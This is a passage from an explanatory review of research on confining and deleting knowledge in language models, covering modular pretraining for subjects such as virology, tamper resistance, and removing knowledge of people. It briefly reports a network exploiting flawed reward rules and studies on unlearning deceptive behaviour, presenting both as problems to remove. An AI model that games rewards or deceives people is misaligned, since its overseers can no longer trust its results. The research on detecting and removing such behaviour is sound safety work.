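| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Confining biology to reserved parts and deleting them | 350 |

Confining the knowledge also helps when labels are unreliable. Once the reserved parts begin to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those parts too. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the model's training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish words and word fragments. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 1 million.

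In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled this approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and an operator can switch each module on or off. Switching modules off worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data, and the gap between models with and without a subject widened as the models grew. When only half of the training data had labels, the modules did much better than filtering. With the modules off, the model performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model.

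A separate module for minds would suit developers who disagree about how much an AI should know about people, because they could turn it on for a system helping in Ann's kitchen and off when the same system designs turbines. But Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to remove an unwanted ability cleanly when it overlaps heavily with abilities the developer wants to keep.

These results also depend on how someone tries to bring the knowledge back. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear or reverse after a change that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same. Missing information therefore doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

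### Removing knowledge of people

Knowledge of people is much harder to filter out of training data than virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Only 3.7% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment was about biology, whereas beliefs and wishes appear in almost every novel, news report and email. Removing all the text that mentions them would leave very little to train on. A filtered model can also use information that someone supplies later, so a model trained without any psychology might still apply a textbook that a user pasted in.

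Developers might instead remove a particular use of the mind model, such as deception. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined a network's habit of exploiting flawed reward rules to parts they had added, then deleted those parts with little or no loss of performance on the intended task. However, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing socially harmful behaviour is a different problem from removing dangerous knowledge, because networks represent the two differently. Removing deception can also have side effects. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) discusses honesty training that leaves an assistant unable to keep a surprise or stay in character.

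Changing how a model talks about minds may also leave its ability to model them intact. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that disabling a model's safety mechanisms made it attribute much more of a mind to itself but hardly changed its scores on two theory-of-mind tests. A developer who trained a system to stop describing people's thoughts would therefore need to check whether it could still predict their behavior.

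Some of the ability to track beliefs may not be knowledge of people, since the language models that Sahin and colleagues studied rely largely on general machinery for outdated information. Deleting everything such a model knows about psychology might leave that machinery intact, so the model could still work out that Ann will open the left door. Deleting the machinery as well would probably make the model worse at tracking photographs, timetables and other records that no longer match the world.
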